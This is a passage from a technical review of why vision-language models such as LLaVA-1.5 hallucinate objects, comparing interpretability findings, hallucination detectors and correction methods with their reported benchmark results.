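| Parts with the same function | 29.5% | 17.1% | 14.9% | 41.1% | 15.5% |
| Which object is closer | 85.2% | 62.3% | 61.8% | 88.7% | 65.3% |
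| Matching art style | 76.1% | 53.8% | 43.9% | 67.5% | 53.0% |
| Odd object out | 50.3% | 32.8% | 30.7% | 59.8% | 31.5% |

On most tasks, the model with CLIP did barely better with the picture than with a blank image. The same readouts still worked on the visual tokens after the connector and through most of the language model, so the information was still present there. Adding trainable vectors to the prompt helped little. Fu and colleagues then compared training the encoder, the connector or the language model on 5,000 examples, with the same number of adjustable weights for each. Training the language model helped most on the majority of tasks.

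The gap in the table comes partly from differences in test conditions. The readout receives the exact positions of the points, while the model has to find the labelled points in the picture. The depth readout also had its own training. Zhang (2026), in *Seen but Unsaid*, therefore trained a probe only on the vector at the position where the model writes its answer, so that it had no more help than the model did.

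Zhang's tests of Qwen3-VL-8B showed that evidence can go unused in two ways. On matching parts of similar objects, the model was right 43.8% of the time and a probe at the answer position 43.3%, but a readout from the marked regions did 16.3 points better than the probe. The evidence was in the visual tokens but never reached the answer position. On matching exact copies of random squiggles, the model was right 41% of the time and the probe 64%, so the comparison did reach the answer position. Yet removing the component that the probe relied on, or making it two to four times stronger, changed the model's accuracy by at most 0.2 points, so a probe can evidently read an answer that has no influence on what the model writes.

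Much of this may not apply to naming objects. None of the six tasks has a noun as its answer, and a model that can't match the left legs of two horses may still call both of them horses. *VLMs Need Words* (2026) argues that models do well when they can turn shapes into names and compare the names. It reports a larger gap between internal evidence and answers for shapes without names. Zhang disputes this difference, having found nearly the same gap for nameable shapes and squiggles, but naming improved accuracy in both studies.

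*Seeing but Not Believing* (Liu et al., 2026) also concludes that models from the LLaVA, Qwen, Gemma and InternVL families encode reliable evidence but underuse it.

### Do late layers suppress what earlier ones recognised?

In *MLLM can see?*, an influential paper on invented objects, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2024) argued that models recognise the objects in a picture in their earlier layers, but that the language model's expectations then suppress the right words in the last few layers.

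They first trained probes at each layer to detect whether an object named in a caption was in the picture. The best probe was about 80% accurate for objects that weren't there. They then took 500 COCO photographs, had LLaVA-1.5-7B describe them, and followed the next-word probabilities through the layers at each point where the model had named an absent object. They kept the cases where the model's likely next words also included something in the picture. At some layers, mostly 20 to 28, the true word was more probable than the hallucinated one. By the final layer the order had reversed. In one example, the probability of "umbrella" was high from layer 18 and dropped sharply after layer 30.

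This selection leaves out every hallucination with no true word among the candidates, so the result can't show how common suppression is. The true word also may not name the thing that the model got wrong. Suppose a caption could continue with either "umbrella" or "bird", and the image shows an umbrella but no bird. If "umbrella" leads at layer 25, the model had evidence for the umbrella, but it may not have correctly identified whatever it went on to call a bird.

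Wang and colleagues attribute hallucination to the language model because 91.05% of the hallucinated words were still among the likely next words after the picture was removed. That figure should be compared with the one for objects that are in the picture, since their names are often predictable too. In *Revisit What You See*, removing the visual tokens barely lowered the scores of hallucinated words or of the names of real objects.

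Later work suggests that the pattern depends on the model and the task. *Spotlight and Shadow* (2026) decoded POPE answers from each layer and found that LLaVA-1.5's hallucination rate generally fell with depth, from a peak of 60.87% in the shallow layers. In LLaVA-NeXT, the rate fell and then rose again in the deeper layers. If late suppression caused most false "yes" answers, LLaVA-1.5 should have shown the same rise. *Visual Representations inside the Language Model* (2025) reports a steep late drop in how well the visual tokens can be used to mark out objects. But in LLaVA-1.5, the text positions already have most of the visual information they need by the late layers, so a drop that late may do little harm.

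### Blaming a single component

*A Comprehensive Analysis for Visual Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models* tested the encoder, the connector and the language model separately, and concluded that the language model was not the source of the hallucinations. LLaVA-7B's language model answered 99.7 to 100% of POPE's questions correctly when given a written list of the objects in each image, compared with 85 to 87% for the full model when given the image itself.

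But checking whether "vase" is on a list is much easier than recognizing a vase from 576 visual tokens, so the test is a poor measure of how well the language model uses visual evidence. The language model didn't do well on harder questions even with written evidence. Given lists of attributes and relations, it answered 68.3% of attribute questions and 63.2% of relation questions correctly. LLaVA-7B did better on relations when given the picture (67.6%).

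The connector kept nearly all the category information. Probes on LLaVA-13B classified 72.0% of ImageNet pictures correctly from the connector's input and 70.8% from its output. The evidence against the connector is that the similarity between its output and the word vectors of a matching caption was only 0.03 to 0.06. This may not be a fault in the connector, because LatentLens, by Krojer and colleagues, found that visual tokens entering the language model resemble word vectors from its middle layers more than those at its input.

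*NoLan* found that CLIP was usually right where LLaVA-1.5 hallucinated. This is more informative about the encoder's contribution than CLIP's matching errors alone, which could occur on different pictures from LLaVA's errors. For POPE's random questions, it is fairly direct evidence that LLaVA-1.5 hallucinated objects because it failed to use information the encoder had captured. Random absent objects are the easiest to rule out, so the result may not hold for absent objects that fit the scene, such as a refrigerator missing from a kitchen.

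*Dual-Pathway Circuits of Object Hallucination in Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports contrary evidence. It identified components that tie answers to the image and found that they support the correct answer when the model is right but the hallucinated object when it is wrong. If so, the visual part of the model sometimes supports the wrong object, and hallucination is not only a failure of later layers to use a correct signal.

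### Why ambiguous regions can still matter

The masking test on LLaVA-1.5-7B's captions attributed about twice as many hallucinations to ambiguous regions as to context. Even allowing for the test's missing control, this seems hard to reconcile with an estimate that 84% of errors involve evidence the model already had. Much of the conflict arises because the studies counted different things.

| Study | Task | Error counted | What "visual" or "present" refers to |
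|---|---|---|---|
| *Encoded but Unused* | Choosing an attribute from a list | Wrong attribute of a present object | Classifiers can read the right attribute |
| Zhang and colleagues | Yes-or-no question about an attribute | False "yes" for a present object | The model's own score for "yes" over "no" |
| Fu and colleagues | Matching points, depth and style | Wrong option | A direct readout finds the right option |
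| Wang and colleagues | Captioning | Absent object | A true word leads at an earlier layer |
| Masking test | Captioning | Absent object | The error disappears when the region does |

The choice of objects alone could produce much of the difference. VAW's questions are about objects that an annotator could see well enough to label, so the image usually contains evidence for the model to encode. In captioning, the model's own output determines which objects are mentioned, and the invented ones often correspond to shadows, folds of cloth and distant blurs. Those regions should lack such evidence more often.

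The two divisions also measure different things, since masking tests whether a region contributed to the error and VELens tests whether the right answer is readable. The same error can therefore fall in the majority group of both, as with the plate that had a faint distinguishing trace in the earlier toy example. Its region slightly favoured "plate", so a rank-based probe could rank the right category above the wrong one. The context still made "bowl" the likelier word, so the error is a case of unused evidence. If masking the region also removed the bowl from the caption, the error would count as visual uncertainty too.

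A complete blur removes the evidence that would distinguish the two words, but masking could remove the bowl in the same way. We therefore can't tell from the 2 to 1 ratio how many caption hallucinations involve missing evidence. We can't tell from the 84% figure either, because none of the errors behind it was an invented object.

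## Can reading the identity inside the model catch or prevent hallucinations?

When LLaVA-1.5-7B writes "microwave" while the region it attends to decodes to "vent", a program could catch the error by comparing the two words. Wang and colleagues, who ran the masking test on ambiguous regions, built a detector on this idea and then a method for correcting the errors it finds. Other teams have used different internal signals, some of which don't involve an object's identity.

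### Comparing the word with the region

The consistency check first finds the object words in a caption. In layers 20 to 27, LLaVA-1.5-7B attends to the image much more when it produces an object word than when it produces other words, so the check keeps every word whose average attention to the image in those layers exceeds 0.15. For each word it keeps, it takes the three visual tokens that receive the most attention, decodes each into its top words, and compares these with the word in the caption. The comparison uses WordNet, a database of relations between words, or another measure of similarity, so "car" passes if a token decodes to "vehicle". If no decoded word has a similarity above 0.8, the check flags the caption's word as a hallucination.

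On captions of 500 COCO photographs, the check had a precision of 0.79, a recall of 0.80 and an F1 of 0.79. Two earlier methods, internal confidence and a measure of attention to the image, both had an F1 of 0.68. A score based only on the word's probability had an F1 of 0.62.

Suppose a set of captions names 100 objects and 20 of them are hallucinated, which is about LLaVA-1.5-7B's rate. With the same precision and recall, the check would catch 16 of the 20 and wrongly flag about four real objects.

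The check fails if the attended region decodes to the wrong name. In the fruit-stand example, visual tokens on a papaya decoded to "apple" and "orange", so the hallucinated fruit would pass. The check could also miss errors about the exact kind of object. If a patch on a finch decodes to "bird", that may be similar enough to "sparrow" for the wrong name to pass.

### Other internal signals

Internal confidence, which Nick Jiang, Kachinthaya and colleagues introduced in 2024, doesn't use attention. It applies the logit lens to every visual token at every layer and takes the highest probability that the object's name reaches anywhere:

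confidence(o) = max over tokens i and layers ℓ of softmax(W_U h_ℓ,i)[o]

In LLaVA-1.5-7B, this is the maximum of 576 × 32 = 18,432 readings. One stray reading can therefore make an absent object look real.

Park and Li (2025), in *GLSIM*, tried to fix this by combining two scores. The local score takes the 32 visual tokens that the logit lens links most strongly to the object's name and averages the cosine similarity between their vectors and the vector of the word in the caption. The global score is the similarity between the word's vector and the vector at the last position of the user's request, which has absorbed information about the whole scene. With the weights that worked best, the result is

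score = 0.6 × global + 0.4 × local

The global and local scores can each catch errors that the other misses. When a model hallucinated a dining table in a birthday scene, the global score was high because tables fit the setting, but the local score was low. When a model hallucinated a handbag beside a motorcycle, the local score was high because of the leather seat, but the global score was low.

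The detector from Wen and colleagues relies mainly on how attention moves between layers. For each pair of neighbouring layers, it compares the shares of attention that the visual tokens receive:

drift = Σ p_new log(p_new / p_old)

If two regions each keep half the attention, the drift is 0. If the split changes to 90% and 10%, the drift is 0.9 ln 1.8 + 0.1 ln 0.2 = 0.37. In Qwen2.5-VL-7B, hallucinated objects had more drift than real ones, especially in layers 8 to 16. A small trained network combines the drift values with the word's probability before and after masking the area that received the most attention.

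The table shows how well these signals separate real from hallucinated objects in LLaVA-1.5-7B's captions of COCO photographs. The measure is AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen real object gets a better score than a randomly chosen hallucinated one.

| Signal | Park and Li's test | Wen and colleagues' test |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the word | 63.7% | 71.5% |
| Internal confidence | 72.9% | 76.5% |
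| Attention to the image in layers 5 to 18 | 74.7% | 80.9% |
| GLSIM | 83.7% | 52.9% |
| Attention drift with masking | not tested | 87.4% |

GLSIM was the best method in its own paper but performed close to chance in the later test. Wen and colleagues don't explain the difference. Park and Li found that the score depends on which layer supplies the word's vector, so different settings may explain the gap. A detector that requires no training may still need careful adjustment to work.

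Wen and colleagues' best detector barely uses identity. Attention drift measures only whether attention moves, not what the model attends to. It reached 85.7% alone, and adding the masking signal raised this by 1.7 points. However, the network was trained on labelled captions, unlike GLSIM and internal confidence, and the comparison leaves out the consistency check. We therefore don't know whether decoding the attended region would catch errors that attention drift misses.

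Trained detectors also lose accuracy on new data. For LLaVA-1.5-7B, the drift detector's AUC on Pascal VOC, another collection of labelled photographs, was 94.9% when it was trained on that collection and 86.7% when it was trained on POPE. Its AUC on POPE was 81.4% when it was trained on POPE and 74.8% when it was trained on Pascal VOC.

Detectors with similar accuracy can have very different AUCs. On Qwen2.5-VL-7B's captions, all seven methods compared were 86.6 to 87.6% accurate, but their AUCs ranged from 63.6% to 82.6%. Probably about 87% of the objects were real, so a detector that never flagged anything would have been about as accurate.

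### One pass through masking and evidence injection

Wang and colleagues identify two causes of hallucination, an ambiguous region and a contextual prior, and their method corrects each differently. Suppose a kitchen photograph shows a blurred plate and a vent, and LLaVA-1.5-7B writes "a bowl and a microwave". The tokens behind "bowl" decode to "round" and "white", and those behind "microwave" decode to "vent", so the consistency check flags both words.

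The method then covers the attended patches for both words and generates a new caption. The masked picture is

I_masked = (1 − M) · I + M · μ

where M is 1 in the covered patches and 0 elsewhere, and μ is a neutral filler such as the picture's average colour. If the new caption leaves out the bowl but still mentions a microwave, the method treats the bowl as solved. The caption now says nothing about the plate, although "dish" would have been correct.

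For the microwave, the method mixes two sets of scores at the point where the model chooses the noun. One set comes from applying the logit lens to the most-attended region, and the other is the model's ordinary output for the masked picture:

z = (1 − α) · z_region + α · z_masked

Suppose the region's scores are 1 for "microwave" and 6 for "vent", while the model's scores are 6 and 4. With α at 0.6,

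z(microwave) = 0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × 6 = 4.0

z(vent) = 0.4 × 6 + 0.6 × 4 = 4.8

If these were the only two words, the probability of "vent" would rise from 12% to 69%. With α above about 0.71, "microwave" would still be more likely. With a much lower α, the region's top word could outweigh the sentence's context, which is a problem if that word is a comma or doesn't fit the grammar.

In LLaVA-1.5-7B, the full method lowered the share of captions with a hallucination from 49.8% to 26.8%, and the share of hallucinated objects from 20.4% to 10.0%. A model could achieve this by mentioning fewer objects, so coverage matters too. Wang and colleagues measured coverage on AMBER, a separate set of 1,004 pictures with detailed object labels. The share of labelled objects that the captions mentioned barely rose, from 51.0% to 51.2%, while the share of captions with a hallucination fell from 32.0% to 14.7%.

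### Methods that assume other failures

Jiang and colleagues assume that hallucinations arise when attention heads in the middle layers focus on different objects. Their method combines information from the heads to adjust the model's attention to the image. On average across the three models tested, it lowered the share of captions with a hallucination by up to 24.1 percentage points.

Another possibility is that useful information fades after the middle layers. Li, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Tracing of Object Representations in Large Vision Language Models*, first tested which parts of the model matter for recognising an object. They asked whether an object was in a picture, added noise to the picture, and then restored one part of the model's internal activity from the clean run. The recovery rate is

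(P_restored − P_noisy) / (P_clean − P_noisy)

If noise lowers the probability of "yes" from 0.9 to 0.3 and restoring one part brings it back to 0.6, that part has a recovery rate of 0.5. In LLaVA-1.5-7B and Qwen-VL-Chat, the attention output at the last position had a strong effect in the middle layers.

Their correction method carries these outputs forward. It takes the attention outputs a_k from the three layers with the highest recovery rates R_k and adds them to the outputs of up to ten later layers:

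a′_ℓ = a_ℓ + λ Σ R_k a_k

It then rescales the result to its original length and does the same for the other main part of each layer, the feed-forward network. In LLaVA-1.5-7B, the share of captions with a hallucination fell from 52.8% to 34.6%, and the share of hallucinated objects from 15.9% to 11.5%. Coverage of the objects in the COCO photographs rose slightly, from 77.3% to 78.2%.

The results are less clear for Qwen2-VL-7B, a newer model. The share of captions with a hallucination fell from 24.8% to 14.2%, but the share of hallucinated objects fell only from 7.2% to 6.5%. Shorter captions could produce this pattern, and the researchers don't report caption length or coverage for this model.

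The choice of layers matters. On POPE's adversarial questions, the method raised LLaVA-1.5-7B's accuracy from 79.0% to 85.2%. Accuracy was 78.5% with only the first ten layers and 80.4% with only the last ten. Not weighting by the recovery rates lowered accuracy by less than a point.

### Training patches to decode to their objects

All the methods above leave the model's weights alone. Esmaeilkhani and Latecki (2026), in *Logit Lens Supervision for Patch-Level Explanations in Vision-Language Models*, instead trained the model so that its visual tokens decode to the right names. For a picture of a cat, they added this penalty to the usual training:

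L = −mean over patches inside the box of log p(cat) − mean over patches outside it of log(1 − p(cat))

The penalty is small when patches in the cat's bounding box decode to "cat" and other patches do not. The table shows accuracy on POPE's popular set.

| Model | Before training | Ordinary training | With the added penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 86.2% | 90.0% | 92.4% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 86.8% | 90.5% | 93.9% |

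More than half of the improvement came from ordinary training on about 160,000 questions of the same kind, and the penalty itself added only 2.4 and 3.4 points. In a harder test, the researchers trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B on a different task, locating objects from descriptions. Its POPE accuracy was then 86.3% with ordinary training. With the penalty it was 87.9%, only about a point higher than the original model's.

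The training made the names far easier to read, roughly tripling the strength of an object's name inside its box relative to the whole picture. But the penalty applies to the last layer, and no later layer uses that layer's visual tokens. Clearer names there can't directly improve the answer, so the gains must come from changes the training made to earlier layers.

### What successful corrections reveal about the cause

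A method's success doesn't show that the failure it assumes is common, as Wang and colleagues' comparison illustrates. The table gives their results for LLaVA-1.5-7B, including those for a method from the *MLLM can see?* team and for PAI, a 2024 method.

| Method | Assumed failure | Captions with a hallucination (COCO) | Coverage (AMBER) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 49.8% | 51.0% |
| Correcting the final scores with an earlier layer's | Late suppression of the right word | 37.3% | 46.4% |
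| Combining attention heads | Heads focus on different objects | 32.1% | 50.2% |
| PAI: more attention to the image, less weight on the text | Too little use of the image | 29.8% | 50.7% |
| Masking and evidence injection | Ambiguous region or contextual prior | 26.8% | 51.2% |

The four methods' reductions add up to 73 percentage points, but only 49.8% of the captions originally had a hallucination, so the methods must fix many of the same captions. Hallucinated words often score only slightly higher than the alternatives, so several kinds of intervention can remove the same word.

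The two steps of Wang and colleagues' method may overlap in the same way. Evidence injection can only correct the errors that masking leaves behind, so the number of errors each step removes depends partly on which step runs first.

*Encoded but Unused* offers a better test because it compares the same correction on two groups of errors. The researchers directed the model's attention to the object in the question by adding 2 to the attention scores of the visual tokens inside its box, before softmax. This multiplies their weight relative to everything else by e², or about 7.4. If the object had 5% of the attention, its new share would be

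0.05 × 7.4 / (0.95 + 0.05 × 7.4) = 28%

The change corrected 25.2% of the errors where the VELens classifiers had detected evidence for the right answer, but only 12% of those where they had not. This supports the idea that some errors occur because the model doesn't use evidence it has. However, errors about small or blurred objects may be harder to correct for other reasons, and the model chose from as few as five options, so some answers could become correct by chance. Increasing attention to a random region would help measure how often that happens.

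The method also left three-quarters of the errors with evidence uncorrected, even though it supplied the object's location. Either attending to the right place is not enough for the model to answer correctly, or some of the evidence was too weak to determine the answer.

The intervention also made 4.7% of correct answers wrong. If these rates apply to LLaVA-1.6-7B, which got 39.2% of the questions wrong, the intervention would correct about 9 of every 100 answers and make about 3 correct ones wrong. The model's accuracy would rise from about 61% to 67%, but someone would have to mark the object's location in each picture.

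### Limits on practical use

The methods differ greatly in how much computation they add. Carrying middle-layer vectors forward increased LLaVA-1.5-7B's time per word only from 36.0 to 36.5 milliseconds, while PAI took 2.6 times as long as the unmodified model. Masking requires a second caption whenever the check flags a word, and evidence injection then changes the generation again. The drift detector needs an extra run with a masked picture for each object, but it keeps most of its performance without that step.

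Reported gains also vary between laboratories. With PAI, 29.8% of LLaVA-1.5-7B's captions had a hallucination in Wang and colleagues' test and 38.3% in Li and colleagues', although the rates without PAI differed by only 3 points. This 8.5-point gap is larger than the difference between PAI and the best method in either paper, so small differences in these rankings are weak evidence that one method is better than another. Sampling adds uncertainty too, since a rate of 26.8% on 500 photographs has a 95% margin of error of about 4 points either way.

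Wang and colleagues' method depends on a readable logit lens and on settings chosen for LLaVA-1.5-7B, including the layer range and the attention and similarity thresholds. The method helped Qwen2-VL-7B less, whose visual tokens give meaningful words only in the last layer or two. Its share of captions with a hallucination fell by about a quarter, from 31.4% to 24.0%, compared with almost half for LLaVA-1.5-7B. PAI reached 24.7% on Qwen2-VL-7B without decoding any region, so reading the identity added little there.

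Most of the tests also use COCO's photographs and 80 object categories. On Objects365, which has 365 categories, GLSIM's AUC for LLaVA-1.5-7B fell from 83.7% to 72.6%. Training a model so that its image patches decode to the objects they show requires bounding boxes, which are expensive to collect for rare objects such as bollards.

All of these methods require access to a model's attention weights or internal vectors. Developers of commercial models could use these methods, but customers who receive only the model's text output cannot. The studies tested models of up to about 13 billion parameters, mostly from 2023 to 2025. It is therefore unclear how much the methods would help the largest current models, whose remaining errors may be different.
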